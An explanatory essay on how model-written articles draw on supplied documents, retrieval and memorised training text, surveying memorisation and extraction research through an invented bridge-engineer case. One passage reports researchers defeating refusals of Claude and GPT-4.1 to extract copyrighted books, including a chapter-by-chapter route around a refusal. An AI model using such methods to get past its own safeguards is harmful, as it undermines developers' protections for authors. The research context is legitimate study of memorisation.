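# Where a Model-Written Article Gets Its Information: Supplied Context, Public Sources, Memorised Text and Private Data

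## How a model writes an article from supplied documents

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting what comes next. People use these models to write articles such as encyclopedia entries, company profiles and obituaries, and usually give the model some documents to work from. The finished article can contain statements that are not in those documents. Some come from text the model was trained on, some come from pages the system looked up while producing the article, and others are guesses that fit the surrounding text.

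A reader who finds a surprising sentence in such an article may want to know how it got there, whether anyone can check it and, if it concerns a person, whether that person would want a stranger to read it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A fact that anyone can find on the web may have reached the article another way, and repeating it may still do harm. Understanding why takes some knowledge of how the model writes.

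### Tokens, weights and the cutoff

A model handles text in tokens, which Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines as words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. An article of a thousand words takes upwards of a thousand such steps. (Models that reason before they answer do it by the same process; the reasoning is just more tokens.)

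A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn text into probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a huge collection of text, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's prediction errors. This process also stores facts in the weights. A model predicts the word after "the capital of Norway is" more accurately if its weights somehow encode Oslo as the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls this built-in knowledge parametric memory in its teaching material and describes it as a side effect of training.

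Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that no single weight encodes a fact, and that recall comes from patterns of activity spread across the network. So nobody can look up a fact about Oslo in the weights and see which web page it came from. The weights still hold a lot of information. Türkoğlu cites a test in which GPT-3, with no documents and no worked examples, correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia collection.

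After pre-training, developers train the model further to follow instructions, then fix its weights and release it. The training cutoff is the date where the training data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists one date for the training data and another for reliable knowledge, though for this model both are June 2026. The two dates can differ because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data may include little about the last months before the cutoff. If an article correctly gives a specific detail of something that happened after the cutoff, the detail must have come from somewhere other than the model's weights, unless the model made a lucky guess.

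### What the model has in front of it

A model gets its information from its weights and from the text it can look back on while it writes. The limit on the amount of that text is called the context window. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a window of 1 million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at its estimate of about 500 pages per 200,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 has a 1-million-token window.

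The supplied context is everything placed in the model's context window for a task, including documents, instructions, any search results and notes the system has kept. Processing this material doesn't change the model's weights, so a personnel file supplied for one request is not available for the next unless the system supplies it again. Putting a document in the window also doesn't guarantee that it will affect the output. Türkoğlu describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the performance of GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, could fall by more than 20% depending on where the answer appeared in the input.

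Retrieval-augmented generation automates the choice of documents. A system fetches text that seems relevant to the request and adds it to the context before the model writes. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of related meaning near one another. The system turned each question into a vector too, found the handful of passages that scored closest to it, and joined them to the question. A fairly small language model then wrote the answer from the combined text. Current systems more often call a search engine, and may call it many times, but the fetched text still goes into the context window with everything else.

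This arrangement makes it possible to change the answers without retraining the model. In one of the 2020 tests, which Türkoğlu recounts, the system used a Wikipedia index from 2016 to answer questions about who led various countries. It got 70% right for the leaders of 2016 and 4% for those of 2018. Switching to a newer index changed its answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) complain in *Memory in Large Language Models* that researchers disagree about whether the documents in such a system count as "external" or "contextual" memory. The disagreement seems to be about timing. A page starts in an external store, where its owner can edit or remove it, and when the system fetches it, a copy enters the model's context. The model can then *read* a statement from that copy, as opposed to *recalling* it from its weights.

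### From web pages to a cited article

A model has to retrieve and write more than once to produce a full article. *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes Memory Organization-based Generation (MOG), a system that starts with only a topic and produces an encyclopedia-style article with citations. OpenAI's GPT-4o plans the outline and writes the text, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini does the other language work.

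MOG starts by turning the topic into search queries and fetching web pages. It summarises the pages, derives subtopics from the summary, and searches again on those, down to two levels. In the tests, this found about 65 relevant pages per article on well-documented topics and about 49 on obscure ones.

GPT-4o mini then extracts facts about the topic from each page, writing each as a short sentence that makes sense on its own. The prompt specifies explicit names and times and forbids pronouns such as "she", because a reader who sees "she won it twice" without the original page can't tell who won or what they won. The system links every fact to the page it came from.

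Next comes the outline. The software converts the facts to vectors and groups neighbouring ones into clusters, the model summarises each cluster, and the summaries suggest the headings. Each fact $m$ then goes to the heading $l^*$ whose vector is most similar to its own:

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l'} \operatorname{sim}(m, l')$$

A section that needs more detail goes through the same procedure again and is divided into subsections. The procedure is designed to base headings on material the system actually has. Earlier systems took their outlines from elsewhere, which risked including headings that the material didn't support. Yu and colleagues give the example of a "Controversies" section for which no document in the collection contained relevant material. A model asked to write such a section can do little except recall or invent the content.

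GPT-4o writes one section at a time from the heading and the facts filed under it, with the instruction "Do not improvise with any other information." The model then improves the prose using a refining prompt that includes the topic and the draft but not the list of facts, so it can't check its new wording against them.

The software adds citations after the article is written. It splits the article into sentences, and for each one a model picks the best-matching texts from a list of sources. A sentence that the model produced from its training data therefore gets a citation if it happens to agree with a collected page, just as a sentence based on that page would.

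With GPT-4o mini as judge, MOG reached a citation recall (roughly, the share of sentences that the cited sources support) of 85% on the well-documented topics and 82% on the obscure ones. The remaining sentences may include statements the model recalled, real facts distorted in the writing, and sentences whose proper source the citation step failed to pick. Support from a source also doesn't guarantee that a sentence is correct. Yu and colleagues' sample article on the 2023 Southeast Asian Games gives the number of events as 632 in its introduction and 584 further down, with citations both times. Presumably the collected pages gave different figures and the system repeated both.

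### Why the finished sentence carries no mark

The order not to improvise is itself just more text in the context. It shifts the probabilities, often usefully, but it does not disconnect the weights. Türkoğlu reports that on tasks where the answer was supposed to come only from the supplied text, GPT-3 added information from outside it 41% of the time, and InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback to follow instructions, 21%. Those are old models and the rates say little about current ones. The mechanism has stayed the same, though, and one formula, which Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give in other symbols, covers the lot:

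$$P_w(a_1, \dots, a_n \mid D, R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_w(a_i \mid D, R, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The set of documents $D$ and the request $R$ are both in the model's context window. The article consists of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. Each factor has the form $p_w(a_i \mid D, R, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})$, where $w$ stands for the model's weights and $a_1$ to $a_{i-1}$ are the tokens already written. Every factor includes both possible sources of information, the documents and the weights, with no separate term for each. The model outputs each token without a label showing which source it came from.

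In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, a model seems to have started a book title from a retrieved document and finished it from memory. One version of their system computed how much each retrieved document contributed to each token. When it wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, the document that mentions *The Sun Also Rises* contributed most at the word "Sun", but no document stood out for the rest of the title. The researchers also gave the words "The Sun" to the same kind of language model without any documents, and it completed the title. On a set of questions that people had put to a search engine, the system gave the right answer in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained it.

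A model's internal activity can differ depending on whether it is reading supplied text or recalling memorised text. Brink and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and it distinguished reading from recall with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. However, each of their test cases made only one source available. Trinh and colleagues studied cases where some of the supplied passages repeat what the weights already hold. They adapted four existing methods, most of which remove passages and check how the output changes, and tested whether these could separate passages that repeated training material from new ones. The best method scored 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5. Someone reading a published article also can't see the model's internal activity or run the model again with a passage removed.

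### Route, findability and audience

Three separate questions are worth asking about a sentence in a model-written article. One is about its route, meaning whether the model read the statement in the supplied documents, recalled it from training data or guessed it. A guess is a statement that the model put together from patterns in the documents and training data, though neither contained it. A statement's route can't change after publication.

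Findability concerns the world as it is now. A statement is retrievable if an ordinary reader can find it in a source open to the public, and that can change while the article stays the same, for example when a website closes or a newspaper opens its archive. Audience concerns people and what they expect: whether those who shared the information, or those it describes, meant it to reach this reader. (Whether the statement is true is a further matter again, and no answer to the other questions settles it.)

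An invented case shows how the answers come apart. Ana Ruiz is a bridge engineer in Zaragoza. In November 2026 her firm's press office asks a writing system for an article about her for the public website. It uploads a press release, a newspaper profile and, because all three files were in one folder, an internal personnel note. The system can search public sources, and it keeps a log of what it looks up. The model's cutoff is June 2026. Seven of the article's sentences matter:

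1. Ruiz became the firm's head of bridge design in October 2026. The press release contains this.
2. The Ebro, which her latest bridge crosses, is 930 kilometres long. That is true, and no document mentions it.
3. She came back in September from two months of medical leave. Only the personnel note has this.
4. Her email address is her first name, a full stop and her surname at the firm's domain. No document contains the address, but the press officer's address in the press release has the same form.
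5. "A cable-stayed bridge carries its deck on cables that run straight to one or more towers." The sentence stands word for word in the profile and in an encyclopedia.
6. She won a national engineering prize in 2017. The profile has 2018. An old web page, which the system did not look up, has 2017.
7. The last sentence gives the street and number of her home. The system looked these up in a public property register.

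| Sentence | Route | Can a reader find it? | Meant for this reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Role | Read | Yes | Yes |
| 2. River length | Recalled or guessed | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Medical leave | Read | No | No |
| 4. Email address | Guessed or recalled | Open | Open |
| 5. Cable-stayed bridges | Open: read or recalled | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Award year | Open: recalled, or a slip in copying | Yes, on the old page | Yes |
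| 7. Home address | Read | Yes | Open |

The entries in the route column rely on the three files, the log and the training cutoff. The first row is safe because the appointment came four months after the training data ended. Every entry would be uncertain if we had only the article.

Even with the help, the source of some entries remains uncertain. The model may have read the press officer's email address and applied its form to Ruiz, or Ruiz's address may have been on a conference page in the training data. The address would be the same in both cases, and a test message would not show which happened, because a guess that follows a firm's pattern is often right. The award year matches the old page, so the model may have recalled it, but it may also have got a digit wrong and matched the page by coincidence. Neither explanation establishes which year is correct, because the newspaper may have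 made the mistake.

The model read about both the medical leave and the home address in documents, the first in a file the firm supplied and the second in a register entry the system fetched. A stranger can find the address but not the leave, though this doesn't necessarily make the address harmless to print. Ruiz's address is in the register because she bought a flat, and people consult such registers to find out who owns what. Checking the log or a search engine won't settle whether that purpose covers printing her address under an article about bridges.

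## What it means for text to be memorised in the weights

A model can reproduce a training text word for word without having memorised it. The wording may be so ordinary that any good model would arrive at it, or the text may be in the context window. For example, the sentence about cable-stayed bridges in Ana Ruiz's article also appears word for word in an encyclopedia, and developers routinely train models on encyclopedias. But the newspaper profile in the context window contains the same sentence, so the match with the encyclopedia doesn't show that the model had memorised it.

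Researchers use "memorised" in a sense meant to exclude both. A model has memorised a text if training on it left a trace in the weights strong enough to give the text a higher probability than general command of the language can explain. Extraction happens later, when someone prompts the model and memorised text comes out. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn lawyers against taking "memorised" as a metaphor, since nothing in the model resembles a student preparing for an exam. Nor do the weights hold text as a database does. They hold statistical relationships, which for some texts are strong enough to generate the text again. (A German and an English court, ruling on different models, have disagreed about whether that makes the model itself a copy.)

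### The probability of a passage

The probability that a model generates any fixed passage $s$ after a prompt $p$, written $P(s \mid p)$, is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token of $s$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A researcher who can see these probabilities can calculate $P(s \mid p)$ without waiting for the model to generate the passage. They feed in the prompt and the passage, then multiply the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

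If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage with probability $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, or about once in 194 samples on average. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 580 samples. If each token has a probability of 0.5 instead, the passage's probability drops to about $10^{-15}$, and it will practically never appear. Length matters just as much, since a passage of only ten tokens at 0.9 each has a probability of 0.35.

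### Earlier definitions and their faults

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted training text from a language model in 2021, called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most probable continuation. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Carlini's group acknowledged that this definition is too broad. Many models will repeat a sentence on request, so any string would count as extractable from them. The group avoided this problem by using only short prompts, but still found many false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, which a model continues with high probability whatever text it was trained on.

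In discoverable extraction, which became the standard test, the tester no longer chooses the prompt. In the usual set-up, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes, the tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The model normally uses greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so one attempt is enough.

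The standard test measures what someone can recover if they already have half the passage, which an outsider usually doesn't. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues therefore defined extractable memorisation to cover any prompt that an attacker without the training data could write, even one unrelated to the passage. Their definition includes text that the standard test misses, but it again allows prompts that supply a sentence and ask the model to repeat it.

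Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, objected that both tests give only a yes or a no. Deployed systems usually sample from the probabilities, so one prompt can produce many different outputs. The passage with 0.9 at every token passes the greedy test because the right token is always the most probable, yet sampling reproduces it only once in 194 tries on average. A passage can also fail the greedy test but appear often in samples. Suppose every token is nearly certain except one, where the right token has a probability of 0.45 and a rival has 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the rival every time, while sampling reproduces the passage almost half the time. Probabilistic extraction reports the probability that sampling will produce the passage, and it takes no more computation.

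It doesn't settle how high a probability has to be before it counts as evidence of memorisation.

### Asking the model to repeat a text

A model can repeat a text when asked without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with a public training corpus. They asked it to repeat the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data (the *members*) and of 3,000 entries written after its training cutoff (the *non-members*). It reproduced 70.1% of the members exactly, which on its own could be mistaken for evidence of memorisation. But it also reproduced 70.6% of the non-members, so the success rate doesn't indicate whether a text was in the training data.

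Even serious tests for memorisation can give a positive result for text that a model never saw in training. One published procedure searches for a short string of odd tokens that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed criterion for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token string that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token string for a 23-token quote from the basketball player Jalen Brunson at the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training ended, though that string contained several of his own words. The model may still have memorised the Gretzky line, but passing the test doesn't establish that it did.

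### The matched comparison

Cooper and colleagues propose to build the missing half of these experiments into the definition. A tester who suspects that a model has memorised a text, the candidate, first collects $N$ controls: texts the model never saw, from the same kind of source and of the same format and length. The tester then runs an identical procedure on the candidate and on every control and gives each a score, normally its generation probability. The result is a conformal *p*-value, so called after a branch of statistics that works with ranks:

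$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : \text{score}(c_i) \ge \text{score}(s)\}}{N + 1}$$

Here $s$ is the candidate, $c_1$ to $c_N$ are the controls, and # counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate. The 1 added to the numerator counts the candidate itself. A small value means that hardly any unseen text scores as high as the candidate.

With 999 controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, the cutoff is the tenth-highest control score, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. A candidate that scores strictly above the cutoff has at most nine controls at its level or higher, so its *p*-value is at most (1 + 9)/1,000, or 1%. A candidate that ties with the tenth control has ten at its level or higher, so its *p*-value is 1.1% and it fails.

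If the candidate were an unseen text chosen in the same way as the controls, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 1,000 ranks, so its chance of landing in the top ten would be 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds whatever the distribution of scores looks like. Certifying a false-positive rate below 0.1% would take more than 999 controls.

The test now needs no special rule for prompts that ask the model to repeat a text. Such a request raises the scores of the controls as much as those of the training texts, so the cutoff rises too and the test does not count the text as memorised. The same is true of texts that are easy to predict, like the numbers from 1 to 100, as long as the controls are equally easy.

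Cooper and colleagues discuss the test's limits at length. A candidate that fails may still be in the weights in a form this prompt doesn't bring out. The 1% false-positive rate applies to each text separately, so a tester who runs 5,000 unseen texts should expect about 50 false positives. A new article used as a control may quote an old text that the model saw, which raises the cutoff and makes the test too cautious. The controls may also be harder to predict than the candidates, which lowers the cutoff and pushes the real false-positive rate above 1%. This second fault is more serious, and nobody can rule it out completely.

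### Short endings and long ones

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, which were in OLMo 2 32B's training data, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its cutoff. They gave the base model (the version without instruction training) 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages. The certified false-positive floor, meaning the rate at which the same test flags texts the model can't have memorised, was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent extractions (1.84/7.54), though the comparison doesn't identify which ones.

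With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for the floor, which came from a single control that turned out to reuse older text. So the short test finds ten times as many "memorised" passages as the long one, and far more of them are false positives.

Cooper and colleagues found that the ranking of short and long endings reversed when they used sampling probabilities instead of the greedy yes-or-no test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to stand out from the controls, while a 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. After they subtracted the false-positive rate, 1.06% of the short endings and 2.64% of the long ones counted as memorised. Memorised long endings look rarer in the raw counts because long endings are harder to reproduce, but each successful reproduction is stronger evidence of memorisation.

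For this reason, researchers have long required a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 English words, before claiming extraction (Cooper 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*). Ruiz's cable-stayed sentence has only 16 words, so its agreement with an encyclopedia would be weak evidence that the model had memorised it, even if no supplied document had contained it.

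### Memorised text that never appears

The numbers become stranger with whole books. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has published, on four books in its training data. Each had a control by the same author from after the cutoff: Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, for example, went with his 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*. They slid a window along each book, gave the model 50 tokens and computed the probability of the next 50. As the cutoff for each pair they used the highest score anywhere in the newer book, after removing quotations from older works. (*Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven".)

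The cutoffs ran from about $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$, which over 50 tokens is a geometric mean of about 0.29 to 0.38 per token. No passage from the newer books scored higher than that. A passage can therefore count as memorised even when its total probability is tiny. One from the old book that averages 0.6 per token is still very unlikely as a whole, but its probability is far higher than any the model gives to comparable prose it hasn't seen.

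By this standard, the model had memorised over two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), just over half of *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and nearly a third of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Only one window met the standard in the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which is reassuring because it shows that the method doesn't find extensive memorisation in every book. Neighbouring windows overlap, so these cutoffs are only the highest score seen in one book and have no certified false-positive rate. If the required score is 100,000 times higher than the cutoff, the first three figures fall to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

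Most of this text will never appear in an output. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable" for text that passes the matched comparison and is also almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable, or 18.7% if a few tokens may differ. To qualify, a 50-token passage needs an average probability of about 0.81 per token.

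Even these figures overstate the chance of memorised text appearing in an article, because the tester gives the model the 50 tokens that come just before each passage. A press office that wants a page about a bridge engineer supplies no such text, and it asks only once or a few times. Any memorised text that appears without such a prompt is probably very strongly memorised and suited to the subject.

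### Long texts from deployed models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests on 13 models with downloadable weights, some of which had memorised substantial parts of at least some books. Commercial models are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse requests to reproduce books, and often filter the output as well.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. For one novel, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were these:

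| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, but most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. No model produced any text from a novel published in July 2025, after every model's cutoff, as expected if the method detects memorisation.

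The table can't be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted their settings separately for each one and had to defeat the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 but not those of the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more laborious chapter-by-chapter attempt recovered more, so a refusal is weak evidence about what is in the weights. The results also apply only to the versions tested, which their developers have since replaced. Newer models appear to memorise text too. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew a widely used coding benchmark after finding that frontier models reproduced its reference solutions exactly or almost exactly.

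Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a larger claim in *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models*. They gave three large models, including GPT-4o, further training on particular authors' books, then measured how much the models would reproduce of other books held back from that training. They reported up to 85–90%. Cooper thinks the figure is invalid. It counts every run of five or more matching words, pooled over a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and the requests contained names, events and phrases from the excerpt. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, Liu and colleagues reported that the model had reproduced between 20% and 51% of the book, though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 consecutive words.

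The experiment has no control with books published after the cutoff. In a weaker check, GPT-4o with further training on made-up stories still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which suggests that the measure's baseline is well above zero. Cooper does accept the long matches, the largest of about 460 words, as real extraction. That seems the right standard, but Cooper is also an author of the matched comparison and of both book studies, so the standard and the criticism come largely from one circle of researchers.

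### What makes a model memorise

Researchers first identified repetition and model size as causes of memorisation. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 2022 study by Carlini and colleagues found that the amount of training text models reproduced rose consistently with the capacity of the model and the number of times a text occurred in the training data. Such studies use existing training data without altering it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A sentence that occurs a thousand times on the web may also be simple, which could itself make it easier to memorise.

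Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, got round this by training their own models, with 1 billion or 8 billion weights, on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They added book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts to the training data, and randomly chose whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so any difference between texts that appeared often and texts that never appeared is due to the repetition. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller collection, too little to disturb the rest of the training.

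Repetition increased memorisation, but the effect depended on how many copies there were relative to the rest of the training data. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. The 8-billion-weight models memorised texts after fewer copies than the 1-billion-weight models did. When all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them, because memorisation faded without further exposure. When they all came in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread throughout training.

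A longer prompt recovers more memorised text. When the smaller training collection contained just 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on it could almost always pick a missing detail from a list if given most of the biography. It did much worse when given only the name. Passages from popular books were barely easier to recover than passages from obscure ones, although the web presumably contains more discussion of the popular books.

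Whether a passage counts as memorised also depends on the measure. When the training data contained four copies of some Wikipedia passages, the larger model gave them a clearly higher probability than it would have otherwise, but exact reproduction increased only at 16 copies. These counts are not a reliable guide to commercial models, which are much bigger and train on far more text. Llama 3, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as the largest Hubble run. The directions of the effects are more likely to hold in commercial models.

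### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference means testing whether a given text was in the training data, without requiring the model to reproduce it. The simplest method measures how well the model predicts the text, on the theory that models predict text they were trained on better than other text. Researchers often report success as the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

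Wei and colleagues tried four such methods on their largest model. For texts that occurred once in the training data, the methods were barely better than chance, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.58. The AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.94 at 16 copies, depending on the method and the kind of text, and to almost 1 at 64 copies. A page about a little-known engineer may well occur only once or twice in the training data, so a negative result for such a page means very little.

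The matched comparison is also a membership test, one that compares the text with other texts on a single model. In the strongest traditional attacks, the tester instead trains many models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. A closely related idea, counterfactual memorisation, defines the memorisation of a text as the difference in performance on it between models trained with it and models trained without it. This is a very direct measure, but retraining a commercial model dozens of times to test one paragraph is impractical.

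Comparing texts a model was trained on with texts it wasn't can mislead if the two groups come from different periods. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that used Wikipedia articles from before a model's cutoff as members and later ones as non-members. Other researchers then pointed out that dates and other signs of when the articles were written distinguished the later ones. The Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues also takes its controls from after the cutoff. If entries from 2024 are harder to predict because they deal with new events, the floor of 1.84% is too low and the true share of false extractions is above a quarter. This seems unlikely to explain the result for 50-token endings, where the two groups differed by a factor of nearly twenty. The random insertions in the Hubble models avoid the problem of dates.

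### Whether the estimates are too high

Some researchers think the field has been counting far too much as memorisation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The training data may contain exactly that sentence, but "John Doe" is a common placeholder and would be likely anyway. They propose to call an ending $s$ memorised only if it is probable after its own beginning $p$ and also much more probable there than after other beginnings:

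$$P(s \mid p) > m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The tester chooses the thresholds $m$ and $n$, and estimates $P(s)$ by averaging the probability of the ending over many beginnings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that count as memorised under the older criterion failed the new one. They checked their ratio against counterfactual memorisation for 50 sequences in a very small model, and found a correlation of 0.71. That result is encouraging, but it is limited support for the percentages reported for much bigger models.

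How much this reduces the earlier figures depends on what one wants to know. Suppose a software licence occurs in the training data a hundred thousand times. A model may produce its clauses after many different beginnings, so the ratio is low and the text counts as "common" under the new criterion. Under a matched comparison it would count as memorised, because no unseen legal prose of that length would come close to its probability. The ratio is useful for asking whether one particular pairing of beginning and ending made a difference. Someone who wants to know where an article got its words needs the matched comparison, because the words came from the weights, whichever copies of the licence put them there.

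In two separate 2025 papers, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues and John Morris and colleagues go further and argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation, because models can exactly complete texts they never trained on. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-copies from its supposedly unseen texts. A model trained on fifty slightly different versions of a passage from the US Constitution has effectively been trained on the passage itself. This reply is convincing for long texts, but the sceptics are largely right about short ones, as the 10-token result shows.

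A model also has to memorise some things to be useful. The general patterns of language do not imply that the Ebro is 930 kilometres long, so a model that states this without being given a document almost certainly has the figure in its weights. Wei and colleagues likewise say that memorisation helps performance on tasks that call for factual knowledge. This justifies storing facts more than it justifies storing four hundred words of a novel in their original order, and the experiments with timing and dilution suggest that developers have some control over such verbatim memorisation.

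### A memorised wording and a memorised fact

A model can learn a fact without memorising the sentence that stated it, and can memorise the sentence without learning the fact. Wei and colleagues trained additional models on invented biographies, using many different wordings instead of exact copies. These models could supply the details when asked in new ways. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at supplying details from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies, so varied wording apparently made the facts easier to retrieve.

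A model can memorise text in a form it can't use for anything else. Wei and colleagues found this with WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses the word that fits a gap. They put some of its questions into the training data as multiple-choice items with the answers. When they later posed the same questions as gaps to fill, the model did worse on them than on questions it had never seen, and its accuracy fell as the number of copies in the training data rose. A model can also remember one detail from a document but not another.

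Ahmed and colleagues came across something similar in GPT-4.1's attempts to continue *A Game of Thrones*. None of its output passed their test for extraction. It nevertheless contained characters and plot elements from the book, in prose that the book doesn't contain. (They looked at examples only, and didn't measure how common this is.)

Nearly all tests of memorisation concern wording, and they need long passages. The year of Ruiz's engineering prize is only a token or two long, so finding the same year on an old web page is weaker evidence of memorisation than a 50-token match for a paragraph.

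## Whether a statement was read from the context or recalled

It is hard to tell whether the sentence about cable-stayed bridges in Ana Ruiz's article was read or recalled. The newspaper profile contains it and the weights may hold it too, so either route would produce the same words. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) call this problem "the attribution blind spot" in their paper of the same name. They expect it to be common because the collections that systems search often overlap with the training data.

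The question may not have a single answer. Brink and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that information from the context and from the weights mostly takes separate paths through the network. Neither cancels the other, and the model gives the answer that builds up more strength across the layers. For the bridge sentence, the profile and the weights may both have raised the probability of the same words, and either might have been enough on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Researchers therefore usually ask which source was dominant, and even that is hard to establish when the two agree.

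The year of Ruiz's engineering prize is easier to trace. The article has 2017 where the profile has 2018, so the model either recalled the year or miscopied it. Most experiments on this subject deliberately create such a disagreement so that reading and recall produce different outputs.

### Running the model again with different documents

Someone who has the files and access to the model can generate the article again after removing a document, replacing it with an irrelevant one, or changing a fact in it. The results show what the model does in the new run and support only an inference about the original one. Because models usually sample their words, a fair test also needs several runs of each version, or the model's probabilities for the words.

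Removing a document gives a clear result when the statement disappears. If the press office deletes the personnel note and no new draft mentions Ruiz's medical leave, the model needed the note. If it deletes the profile and the bridge sentence still appears, the model can produce that sentence from its weights alone. This doesn't show that the model recalled it the first time, when the profile was available. If a fact appears in both the press release and the profile, the model will still have a source for it after the tester removes one of them, so the tester has to remove every document that contains it.

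With access to probabilities, the tester can measure the effect of removal on a statement $s$:

$$\Delta = \log P_w(s \mid D, R) - \log P_w(s \mid D', R)$$

$D'$ is the set of documents $D$ without the removed document. Suppose the model gives Ruiz's new job title a probability of 0.99 with the press release and 0.001 without it. The natural logarithms differ by 6.9, so the press release mattered a great deal. Suppose it gives the next word of the bridge sentence a probability of 0.99 with the profile and 0.95 without it. The difference is only 0.04, and it would be just as small if the model had copied the word from the profile.

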